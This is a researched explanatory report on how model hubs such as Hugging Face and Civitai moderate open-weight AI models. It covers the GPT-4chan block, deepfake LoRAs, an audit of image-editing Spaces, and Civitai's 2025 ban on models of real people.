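# How model-hosting platforms decide which open AI models to host, and whether that can govern open weights

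## What model hubs host and how they can restrict it

A model hub is a website where people upload trained AI models so that others can download them and, often, try them in the browser. Hugging Face, founded in New York in 2016, runs the largest hub for models of every kind. Civitai, which went online in late 2022, hosts models that make images. People can publish a model without a hub, but most people looking for a model start there, so the rules of a few private companies determine much of what is easy to find. Between them, the two companies have removed models over hate speech and sexual deepfakes. Whether hubs could be used to control open AI models in general depends a good deal on what a hub holds and who still has a copy after the hub removes something.

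### Open weights, base models and LoRAs

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model does its task. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let the public send requests, so they can refuse a request or close an account. Others release open weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. These developers have no comparable way to cut off someone who has already downloaded the model.

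Most people who make a model start with a base model, such as Stable Diffusion for images or GPT-J for text, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset of their choosing. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to do this with less computing power. It leaves the base model's tables of weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For example, a table W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. Its correction can be the product of two thin tables, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000), which hold 16,000 numbers in total. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. The resulting file is small and cannot be used without its base model.

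With enough photographs of one person, a hobbyist can make a LoRA for generating images of that person. Users can also combine add-ons, taking a face from one LoRA and a style or pose from another. They can do this on their own computers, where no host sees it.

### What a hub adds to a file store

Any web server can hold a file of weights, but a hub also makes models easier to find and use. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), the main academic study of how hubs moderate, quotes Hugging Face staff recalling a time when models "were just posted anywhere" and users who found one often could not make it work with their own software. Hugging Face put the models in one searchable place and supplied a free software library that downloads and loads them. According to its *Hub documentation*, each model also has a model card, a page that informs users of the model's limitations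 and biases, and the model's owner can add a widget that lets any visitor try it in the browser. A Space is a whole web page built around a running model, which visitors can use without installing anything.

The hub has grown almost tenfold in three years. Gorwa and Veale counted over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) reported over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces for July 2026 in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research organisation AI Forensics. Public models are free to download. Hugging Face makes money by renting out the hardware on which Spaces run, deploying models for customers on its own infrastructure, and selling subscriptions to organisations. Subscribers get download statistics and finer control over access, and those on the top plan can block access from whole countries.

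Civitai is closer to a social network. Each model's page leads with large sample pictures, and users can rate, like and comment on models and on one another's images. In August 2023 the site had tens of thousands of fine-tuned models and, by one traffic analyst's estimate, 25 to 30 million monthly visits, more than Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale report that it had fewer than ten employees at the time. That autumn it announced a token that users could buy and spend on training models and on premium features. It also introduced bounties, which users offer to others for making a particular model, including models of specific real people. Civitai therefore had a financial interest in activity on the site, whatever people were making there.

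### What a host can do, from a warning to a ban

Hosts have many options short of deleting a model. Hugging Face's content policy lets staff ask the uploader for changes, "unrank" a model, tag it, disable or remove it, restrict interactions, or close the account, according to *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* in ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. The policy is dated April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* shows it was still in force in October 2026. Much of this depends on someone reporting the model. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that a report opens a discussion on the model's page that anyone, including the uploader, can read.

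The mildest measure is a warning. When a repository has the tag "Not For All Audiences", visitors see a pop-up and must click "View Content" to continue. They can also turn off these pop-ups permanently in their settings, according to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* of 2023. The warning helps people avoid violent or sexual material they don't want to see, but it doesn't stop anyone who is looking for it.

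Hosts can lower a model's visibility by dropping it from trending lists and feeds. This hides the model from people who browse but makes no difference to people who follow a link from a video, a Reddit thread or a chat group. Hosts do not disclose this by default, as Gorwa and Veale observe, so outsiders can hardly tell how often they do it.

Disabling a model's in-browser demo is more effective, because it shuts out everyone who cannot or will not set up the software themselves. In 2022, Hugging Face made this a condition for keeping GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an extremist message board, before deciding to block the model altogether. Gorwa and Veale think the measure is fairly limited, since it is easy to run a downloaded model on another company's servers and many of the risks come from automated use at scale. That seems right for hate-speech bots, but it probably underestimates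 the measure's effect on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that people who make such images typically use cloud services and need no technical skill. Still, anyone who has the weights can put up a new demo, so a host that disables one has to keep checking for others.

A login wall requires users to have an account before they can view or download content. GitHub, the software-sharing site, appears to have put one in front of a popular face-swapping tool in 2018 and removed it the following year. Civitai requires an account for potentially sexual material. A login wall deters casual visitors and gives the host a record of which accounts downloaded what. But anyone willing to register can still get access, and the same person can register repeatedly unless the host ties accounts to real identities.

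To download a gated model's files, a visitor must log in and accept the terms, though anyone can read the model's description. Hugging Face's current documentation, *Gated models*, describes two modes. Under automatic approval, the default, a user gets the files as soon as they agree to share their username and email address with the model's author. Under manual approval, the author accepts or rejects each request, and a rejected user cannot apply again. Authors can add questions about employer, country or intended use, and can withdraw access at any time. They can also block users in the European Union, but the system identifies these users by IP address, so someone who routes traffic through a country outside the EU would get through.

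Automatic approval therefore stops few people other than those who refuse to give a name. Gorwa and Veale suggest that, where nobody verifies the contact details, such a gate may be closer to "friction theatre" than to abuse prevention, although having users click to accept explicit terms does make a licence easier to enforce against an identifiable person. Manual approval can be a real barrier. Meta used it for the first release of its Llama 2 language model, collecting requests on its own website and passing the approved names to Hugging Face. But the model's author decides whether to turn gating on and whom to approve. In its 2023 newsletter, Hugging Face mentions only "requesting" that an author turn it on, and an author who wants the widest possible audience for an abusive model is unlikely to screen applicants carefully.

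Gating a model on one page also does not restrict copies on other pages. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user complains of a long wait for Meta's approval to download several later Llama models, and another user suggests downloading an ungated copy from a different account on the site.

A host can also cut off public access to a model entirely. It can ask the owner to make the model private, disable access to the files but leave the page up, or remove the whole page. Leaving the page up keeps some public record. After Hugging Face disabled a model in 2023 that apparently made a synthetic Xi Jinping sing, Gorwa and Veale could still tell from what was left on the page what kind of model it had been. Removing the page breaks every link to it and deletes the documentation and discussion, which makes a re-upload harder to trace to its source and the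 decision harder to criticise. Neither form of removal affects copies that people have already downloaded. In 2024 Civitai also introduced Vault, a paid private store from which users can retrieve models that the site has deleted.

Finally, a hub can ban the user. Closing a Hugging Face account cuts its owner off from every model, dataset and Space in it. This is a serious threat to a laboratory whose products depend on those files, but almost no threat to someone who recently opened an account to upload a single LoRA and can quickly open another. Gorwa and Veale found that Civitai was reluctant to ban users and tended to remove the offending models and images instead.

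### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Models are harder to moderate than posts or pictures, which a moderator can inspect directly. A moderator has to prompt a model to examine it, and no number of harmless outputs rules out a harmful one. Gorwa and Veale attribute this difficulty to models being both containers of content and tools.

A generative model contains content in a fairly literal sense, because it memorises parts of its training data. When researchers gave GPT-J the opening words of passages from its training set, it could correctly continue at least 1 per cent of that data. If a model returns a forbidden text on a simple prompt, hosting the model looks much like hosting the text in compressed form. Models can also produce content that was not in the data in that form, such as an imitation of a singer's voice in a song the singer never sang, or a biography assembled from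 facts scattered over many sources. The host usually cannot see the training data, and inspecting it would not be enough, because the problem may be a combination that first appears in the model's output.

As a tool, the same file can serve many purposes, and its maker cannot foresee them all. Gorwa and Veale describe three ways a host might judge it. The host can look at the intended use, as presented in the title and model card. It can act only when it learns of realised misuse, whatever the maker intended. Or it can consider potential use: what the model can do, how likely people are to use it that way, and how bad the result would be. They compare these tests to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability, which applies regardless of what anyone meant or knew.

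Suppose someone uploads a LoRA of a named actress. The sample pictures are all clothed portraits, and the model card describes the model as fan art.

A platform that judged the LoRA by its intended use would keep it. This test is the easiest to apply because all the evidence is on the LoRA's page, but the uploader writes that page, and one with bad intentions can pass the test just by choosing respectable samples. Gorwa and Veale cite an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found people on Civitai uploading add-ons under coded names that hid whose likeness they reproduced.

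Under the realised-misuse test, the host keeps the LoRA up until someone shows it that the LoRA has produced, for example, a nude image of the actress. The host may have a record of the image if a user made it with the site's own generator. But when a user makes the image on their own computer, the host depends on a victim or journalist to find it and trace it to this LoRA. By the time the host has proof, the actress has already been harmed and other people have copies of the LoRA.

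The potential-use test most likely removes a LoRA of a real person's face, because it can be combined with a base model or a second add-on that draws nudity to make NCII of that person, and nothing in the file prevents this. It is hard to decide how far the test should extend, since political satire also uses real faces, and a general image model may be able to depict a famous actress from its training data without any LoRA. The host has to judge how likely misuse is, and that differs from site to site. According to Gorwa and Veale, a substantial share of Civitai's traffic came from people seeking pornography, so a portrait LoRA was less likely to be innocent there than in a university's repository. Civitai eventually banned all models of real people, which is a form of the potential-use test that a small staff can apply. Moderators only have to recognise a person, but the ban also removes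 harmless models.

A host can also restrict a model without applying any of the three tests. In August 2023, Hugging Face's policy restricted, among many other things, "Content published without the explicit consent of the people represented". If the LoRA counts as content that represents the actress, her lack of consent is enough to restrict it. If it is only a tool that someone might use to represent her, the host must again consider how it is used.

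### The hub as a chokepoint

A hub is a chokepoint if so much traffic passes through it that a rule applied there affects most users. Gorwa and Veale describe Hugging Face as a potential chokepoint because major research organisations, universities and industry laboratories all distribute their work through it. AlleyWatch's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face in $12.93B Deal* (2026) reports that it reaches 18 million developers and more than 200,000 companies. The deal, which Nvidia confirmed in September 2026, would give the leading maker of AI chips control over the largest hub's rules.

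The claim is about download traffic, not about who already has the files. A rule's effect depends on the hub's share of downloads and on how many of the users it refuses get the model elsewhere. In a hypothetical case where a hub carries 90 per cent of a model's downloads and half of the users it refuses find a mirror (a copy at another address), removal prevents 45 per cent of the downloads. The proportion who look for a mirror may be small among casual users but close to all among people set on abuse, and copies are sometimes easy to find. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai deleted its models of real people, users re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face.

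## Hugging Face: the blocking of GPT-4chan and the rules that followed

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained a language model to write like the users of /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many people post racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. He made the model, GPT-4chan, by fine-tuning GPT-J on three and a half years of /pol/ posts, dating from 2016 to 2019. He then let bots use it to post on /pol/ as if they were people. The bots wrote 15,000 posts in one 24-hour period and more than 30,000 over a few days, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in the online magazine The Gradient (2022).

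On 3 June Kilcher released a video about the experiment. He also put the model on Hugging Face, published code for running it on a server, and set up a website where anyone could try it. He did not release the code for the bots. Hugging Face knew about the upload in advance because Kilcher had asked the company how to release the model. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later wrote that gating was not ready at the time and that the company probably should have asked Kilcher to wait.

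Hugging Face changed its position twice by the middle of June. After an internal debate, it first kept the model up on condition that the model card and video carried clear warnings and the in-browser demo on the model's page stayed off. When users objected, it hurriedly released its new gating feature and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards it blocked downloads because it found no way of gating the model that would ensure it was used only for research. The notice it left on the page mentions the model's "research scope" and lists hate speech, spam and harassment among the misuses.

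By then the model had been downloaded more than 1,400 times. Kurenkov thought the downloaders were clearly not academics who wanted it for research, but download counts don't show who downloaded a file or why. Several people had also put copies elsewhere, including one on the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library.

### The argument on the model's page

Much of the dispute took place on the model's discussion page. A user called KCramer began it in *Decision to Post*. KCramer accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on 4chan and test it, but could not understand why Kilcher had let the model write 30,000 unfiltered posts.

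Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, agreed. The bots had exposed people on the forum, many of them teenagers by her account, to discriminatory comments without their knowledge or consent. She thought no research ethics board would have approved that. Because the model had already been used this way, she wanted Hugging Face to control access to it as medical researchers control access to sensitive patient data. Applicants for such data typically describe their proposed study and sign an agreement on how they will use the data. For MIMIC, a database of hospital records, they must also pass a course in research ethics. She proposed a similar system for GPT-4chan and any later model that could cause harm.

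Registered access works in medicine partly because someone reads the applications and applicants could lose their jobs over misuse. Hugging Face's first gate had little of this, and one user on the page described simply clicking a button. Oakden-Rayner's proposal would have needed staff to assess researchers, which is different work from storing files.

Kilcher replied that the hub was only "storage space" for the model and that his experiment on 4chan was separate. He asked Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm that access to GPT-4chan had caused and that GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" could not have. All three alternatives were already freely available.

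Kilcher was right to ask what this particular model added. But he asked for a documented case within days of the release, and critics would have had trouble proving that someone had used GPT-4chan to harass people, because anonymous posts rarely identify the model that wrote them. Kurenkov answered in The Gradient that the model saved work for anyone who wanted to build a hate-speech bot, since Kilcher had already tuned it to produce such text. Kilcher conceded that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant. The effect probably depended on the person's skills. Someone who could fine-tune a model needed only GPT-J and the 4chan dataset, which was already public. For someone who could program but had never trained a model, the download removed a real obstacle.

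Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would have tried to discourage it. But he defended hosting the model under the first two conditions. He said researchers could use it to see what training on such data does, and to study a part of the web that was sometimes already in the training data of large language models. GPT-4chan had also outperformed GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Delangue thought this result helped show the limits of existing benchmarks.

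The score is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each question has four possible answers, random guessing gets 25 per cent right. A model that has learned popular misconceptions will tend to choose wrong answers and score below that. If further training makes it forget some of them, its answers become more random and its score rises towards 25 per cent, even though it has learned nothing true. Kurenkov thought this was the likely explanation, because all three models did worse than chance on the multiple-choice version. On the version where models write their own answers, TruthfulQA counts an irrelevant but true reply as truthful, which could also have helped GPT-4chan. Delangue's point about benchmarks still holds, but researchers could have examined the flaw without everyone having access to the weights.

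Other users thought turning off the demo did not address the main danger, automated use of the downloaded model, which Kilcher had demonstrated with his own bots. One of them, smurtis, wanted Hugging Face to disable access until gating was ready, and two others agreed.

Some of the model's defenders on the page came close to arguing that a model is only a tool. One asked what would stop people from training their own version and called the restrictions "kind of a pointless endeavor". Another, Aspie96, thought Hugging Face should allow the model and had made a mirror for that reason. The restrictions kept one user, who said they wanted the model for research, from loading it even after they clicked through the gate. Aspie96 gave them the link to the Internet Archive, which anyone else could also follow.

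On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, two Stanford professors, circulated a statement that hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed. Its title condemned the "deployment" of GPT-4chan, meaning the bots, which were the part of the affair that Hugging Face could not control. The site has since hosted other models called "GPT4chan", whose maker says that the training data excludes /pol/. If so, hosting them does not reverse the 2022 decision, because they lack the data that made the blocked model notorious.

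### From almost no rules to a consent policy

Hugging Face had almost no written rules on uploads in 2021, so it had little to cite when it blocked GPT-4chan. It published a content policy in August 2022, two months after the block. In its 2023 newsletter, Hugging Face noted that it had also added a reporting feature and was promoting licences that restrict harmful uses.

Hugging Face rewrote its rules on 15 June 2023, this time with models in mind. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presents consent as the policy's core value. The company applied consent to what users see on the site and to how models and other content represent people. It also preferred that uploaders and their critics settle disputes in public discussions, with staff "intervening only when necessary".

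The principle of consent fairly clearly rules out a model for undressing a named actress. It is less helpful with GPT-4chan, which imitated a crowd of anonymous people and harmed whoever read its output. Hugging Face has also applied the principle unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company removed models of Xi singing but not similar ones of Joe Biden.

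The policy now in force bans any sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without explicit consent, and the publication of others' private information without permission, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action". ConductAtlas notes that staff may also restrict material outside the listed categories after assessing new risks case by case. This clause would cover another GPT-4chan, though uploaders would find it hard to predict what the company will decide. Those who disagree with a decision can complain by email.

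In November 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns about compliance. Uploaders must now take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their models to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The rule is narrower than the company's own ban because it does not cover sexual images of adults. Hugging Face has to enforce it only after learning of a breach, so enforcement depends heavily on how hard the company looks for breaches. If it learns of one and does not act, it faces possible action from eSafety.

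### Models of celebrities and politicians

Models of real people, many of which users had copied from Civitai, were an early test of the consent rule. In July 2025, the AI publication Transformer reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that Hugging Face hosted dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. At least one was for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, and it had been up for almost five months. Transformer found the models more than a week after 404 Media first reported on the copies from Civitai.

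Hugging Face's head of communications replied that the team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. After Transformer sent the addresses of the models, the company removed some but left others up, including a video model of the same actress with a description that referred to a film released when she was 15. It did not ban the users who had uploaded the most.

Eleven months later, there were new targets. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described a single user with more than a dozen LoRAs for making nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. The model of the actress as a teenager was gone. Most of the uploaders from 2025 still appeared to have accounts, though they had lost some or all of their files.

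It was easy to judge what these LoRAs were for, though this is often hard with other models. Their file names showed that they were meant for use with a base model that people mainly use for pornography. A moderator could have found many of them with a text search, without running any of them. Hugging Face probably waited for reports and then dealt with only the reported files.

Uploaders may have become more careful since then. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a research group, told WIRED in July 2026 that dozens of models on the site still named real people, but their sample pictures were now suggestive rather than explicit. A text search would still find the names, but staff would have less evidence of what the models were for.

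### The AI Forensics audit

Using a LoRA of a celebrity takes some skill, but an image-editing Space needs only a photograph and a typed request, so it can target anyone. In their audit, published on 28 July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin examined these Spaces in three ways.

On 25 June they first collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories, then had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent showed any sign that the owner checked the output for forbidden content, and none checked the prompts or pictures users put in. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), puts the number of Spaces reviewed at nearly 500, so 3 per cent is about 15.

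A Space without such a check might still be safe if the model behind it refused sexual requests. The researchers therefore gave the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a short, plain request to undress her, without trying to trick them. Seven complied. This small sample does not show how the thousands of less popular models behave, but it covers the models that visitors were most likely to come across.

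According to WIRED, the models were mostly advertised as general image editors. A host that judged them by their intended use would therefore have kept them, and a ban on models of named people would not have covered them.

Finally, the researchers set up their own decoy image-editing Spaces to see what people would ask for. The decoys recorded each request and returned an error instead of an image. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A second AI model sorted these, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand.

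It classed about 790 of the submissions, or 73 per cent, as sexual. Of these, about 655 (83 per cent) asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, which is six in ten of all submissions. Women made up 95 per cent of the people in these requests. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7 per cent) targeted a minor, which is 5 per cent of all submissions. Only 3.6 per cent of requests involved a recognisable person, so most of the apparent victims were not the celebrities and politicians in Transformer's reports. The researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

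Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73 per cent as a lower bound, because they had not marketed the decoys as sexual. This seems too confident, because many mainstream apps will remove a background but often refuse to undress someone, so people with sexual requests have more reason to try one unfamiliar Space after another. A well-known Space may receive a smaller share of sexual requests. The researchers also logged no accounts or addresses, which protected users' privacy but means a few persistent people could have sent many of the requests. The experiment does establish that a plain image editor on Hugging Face attracts hundreds of sexual requests within a week, which is enough to make the missing safeguards matter.

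### Hugging Face's response

Hassan wrote to Delangue on 30 July, two days after the audit came out. She asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as capable of making NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked how a victim could notify the company, and whether responsibility for preventing misuse lay with Hugging Face, the Space's owner, the model's developer or an outside service provider. She requested answers by 20 August.

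Hugging Face had already addressed that last point with at least one user. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member who posts as no-mad wrote to the owner of a Space after several reports about it. No-mad acknowledged that the owner might not control how people used the Space, but said the owner was responsible for keeping it within the law and the site's guidelines. No-mad asked for guardrails, hinted at further steps if nothing changed, and suggested that the owner stop storing all the pictures people made with the Space. That would keep illegal images off the site but leave less evidence of what people had made there.

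Hugging Face left many of WIRED's questions about moderation unanswered. Some pages that promoted undressing services disappeared after the magazine contacted the company, though WIRED could not establish whether its questions were the reason. According to Hassan's letter, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on it. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Bouchaud disagreed, telling WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily" filter inputs and outputs.

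Automated testing may offer a way around this disagreement. On 5 August Bouchaud and Semenzin announced a prototype that tests whether an app can generate NCII. They ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces, and it automatically identified some that could. The test submits a request and checks the result, as a visitor would, so the company would not have to read every user's prompts. Hugging Face would have to repeat the test, because an owner could change the code after passing, and it would still have to decide what to do about general-purpose editors that fail. But the prototype makes it hard to argue that the company has no practical way to find these Spaces before a victim does.

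France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the audit to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police's service for reporting illegal content online (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings, according to MLex, a news service that covers regulation.

The company's decisions have remained hard to predict in other areas. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in early October 2026 it took down a language model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations but left similar ones up. The content policy bans models "designed" for attacks on computer systems. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safety training, and most of these do not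 state a purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing such training, says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model advertised for offensive cyber operations and not the others.

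## Civitai: rules on deepfakes and abusive content, and the ban on real-person models

Hugging Face has mostly handled real-person models, which reproduce the likeness of an identifiable person, case by case. Civitai allowed these models for two and a half years but did not allow users to show the people in sexual images on the site. In May 2025, it banned all real-person models within a few days.

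Civitai hardly moderated uploads when it opened in late 2022. By 2023, according to Gorwa and Veale, its policy allowed models and images of real people but not in sexual contexts, and prohibited all sexual content involving minors. Software scanned uploaded images, and staff reviewed models tagged as depicting real people. Anyone could also ask Civitai to take down their likeness.

### What the rules missed

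These rules applied to images on the site. But Civitai also hosted models for generating particular sex acts, which users could download and combine on their own computers with a LoRA of a real person. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes online groups where people did this routinely. Members explained to one another how to make non-consensual intimate images of YouTubers, Twitch streamers and little-known Instagram users, and linked to the models they needed on Civitai. They posted the results to Telegram, social media and porn sites, which Civitai's scanners did not cover.

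Civitai had more control over the image generator on its own site. On the day 404 Media published an investigation, Civitai began blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Such a filter works only if the prompt contains a name it can detect. A user described a similar problem with moderating finished images in *Facial Recognition*, a post on Civitai's feedback board. The user argued that the site quickly caught sexual images of famous people but could miss images of less well-known people, especially outside the English-speaking world, and that moderators might dismiss reports of such images because they did not recognise the person.

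Justin Maier, Civitai's chief executive, said that less than 20 per cent of the site's content was "PG-13 or above". For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected Civitai's own ratings for more than 40 million images. The share that counted as not safe for work rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024. Software assigned many of these ratings and tends to misjudge pictures of women as explicit, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the ratings and Maier's figure.

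### Bounties for models of named people

Civitai introduced bounties in autumn 2023. Users described what they wanted, attached example pictures and offered a reward in Buzz, the site's currency, which cost a dollar per 1,000. 404 Media reported in *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* that many early requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and that at least one was for a private person with no significant presence online. An Instagram influencer targeted by one bounty said, "I don't know what measures I could take."

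Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from the first 14 months of Civitai's bounty feature, up to January 2025. They used a language model to find requests for content depicting real people, then checked its results by hand. They confirmed 323 such requests, about 7 per cent of all the bounties, and 289 of these targeted women.

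Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but that count is weak evidence of how people used the results. Most bounties on the site asked for LoRAs, which people could combine with pornographic models even if the request wasn't sexual. Bounties paid five or six dollars on average, so if those for real people were typical, all 323 together were worth less than $2,000. Some requesters also arranged extra payments in the comments, which the researchers could not count. Civitai can't have earned much directly from these requests, but a stranger could order a reusable model of a chosen woman for a few dollars.

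In August 2024 Civitai prohibited bounties for real people, but the requests continued, and it still hosted real-person models. Some of the request pages carried a notice that only work-safe images were allowed, but Ghosh and colleagues found that it was missing from 10 of the 24 sexual requests.

### How many models, and of whom

The main count of real-person models comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which used Civitai's API to list every model tagged "Celebrity". It found 34,439 by the end of 2024, four in five of them LoRAs. Users had downloaded the models 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. The tag was used loosely, as one model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

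Wagner and Cetinic got nearly the same number using a different method, which makes both counts more credible. In January 2025 they counted 33,804 add-on models that Civitai had flagged as showing a "person of interest", 15 per cent of all the add-ons on the site. They then used three language models to identify the person each file depicted, and kept only the cases where at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 different people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The method can only identify people with a public record, so it leaves out private individuals.

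To see whom image models targeted, Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, having excluded those with very few downloads. About 2,080 were of identifiable people, 96 per cent of whom were women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these models and Hugging Face 197.

Download figures don't show what people made with the models, and the researchers did not run any of them, for ethical reasons, but the tags give some indication. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude", though the second figure may be low because tagging a model "nude" risked getting it removed. One uploader wrote in a description that a model of an adult performer tended to produce explicit pictures because of its training data. This went against the spirit of Civitai's policy but, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, not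 its wording, as long as the sample pictures were not explicit.

Making a new real-person model also took little time or equipment. According to tutorials and uploaders' descriptions, it required as few as 20 photographs, as little as 15 minutes, and a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Still, a small number of people uploaded many of the models. About 2,800 users had uploaded celebrity models; half of them had uploaded only one, while one user had uploaded 975. Banning the most active accounts would have slowed uploads considerably, at least until their owners opened new accounts.

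Civitai did better on photorealistic depictions of minors. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model designed to depict minors photorealistically. Its record on drawn material is worse. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and found that, among those whose training captions they could read, 5.6 per cent had captions with terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. The terms show that such content was in the training data of popular models, but they do not prove that a model's maker sought it, because many of the captions came from automatic tagging software built on an anime image board.

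### The bans of April and May 2025

In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, including incest and fetishes involving bodily excretions, along with depictions of self-harm, hypnosis and guns pointed at people. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that it acted under pressure from payment processors. Civitai kept models of real people but made them harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on them.

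This did not satisfy Civitai's card payment processor. Around 20 May, Civitai announced that it was losing card processing. From 23 May, users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

On 22 May, the day before payments stopped, Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applied the ban to both public figures and private individuals, whatever the content's rating. The ban also covered fan art of characters played by famous actors, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Uploaders would keep access to their own files for a short time before Civitai deleted them.

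Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", who needed it done that week. It also cited new laws, naming the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the European Union's AI Act.

Pressure from payment partners explains the ban much better than the laws do. The Take It Down Act targets non-consensual sexual images, and the AI Act's rules on synthetic media mostly require it to be labeled as artificial. Neither required Civitai to delete a model that draws a clothed Indiana Jones, let alone within a week. The laws may have contributed indirectly by making payment firms more nervous about a site that hosted such models.

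Maiberg also attributes the ban to reporting by 404 Media, where he works, a cause Civitai did not mention. 404 Media had reported on Civitai since 2023 without getting real-person models removed, so any effect probably came through the payment firms, which did not want their names connected with NCII. Wagner and Cetinic observe that Civitai presented the ban mainly as a matter of compliance, not as an admission that the models were wrong. In the same announcement, Civitai told users that it had "spoken at length about the value of likeness content".

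### The case for and against a flat ban

Civitai expected the ban to frustrate users, and it ended many harmless uses. Fans could no longer share models of film characters as they appear on screen. Satirists also lost material, including two deleted models of Vladimir Putin, which 404 Media acknowledged people might want to use to mock or criticise him. The rule also stops people from sharing models of themselves.

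A narrower rule would have to separate these uses from abuse, and a model's page rarely gives enough evidence to do so. Consent is just as hard to check. Ghosh and colleagues describe a bounty in which other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the poster replied that the woman in the example pictures was his wife. Civitai had no way to check whether this was true or whether she had consented. Hawkins and colleagues had suggested that platforms require evidence of consent before hosting likeness models. Civitai said it was working with other companies on standards for verifying consent, which might one day allow some of these models back.

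Until such a system exists, a flat ban is probably the better rule for Civitai. Nearly all the models in the *Deepfakes on Demand* sample were of women, and users had for years been combining such models with pornographic ones that the site also offered. The case for a ban would be weaker on a site where political caricature was a large part of the traffic.

The ban is hardest to enforce for private people, who most need it. Software can compare a face with those of known celebrities, but, as Maiberg notes, it would not detect a model of someone who isn't famous. A moderator who sees an unfamiliar face under an invented name cannot tell whether the person is real. Private people may also never learn that someone has made a model of them, since they don't have an agent looking for such models, as an actress might.

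### Where the deleted models went

The removal disrupted the people who made NCII, at least at first. In one Telegram channel, users urged each other to download as many models as they could, then complained that the models were already gone. "The removal of those models really affect me," wrote one prolific creator. Volunteers had started archiving the site earlier in May, when the payment trouble began, but Civitai removed the models sooner than they expected. One volunteer said they could not back up "many thousands" of models.

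On 15 July 2025, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of the deleted models. The archivists had uploaded them under names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so that a search for a celebrity would not find them, and had shared a program for moving models to Hugging Face in batches. To find a model, users went to a separate website and entered its old name, its old Civitai address or its hash, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents that identifies the file. The website showed sample pictures and linked to one or more copies on Hugging Face.

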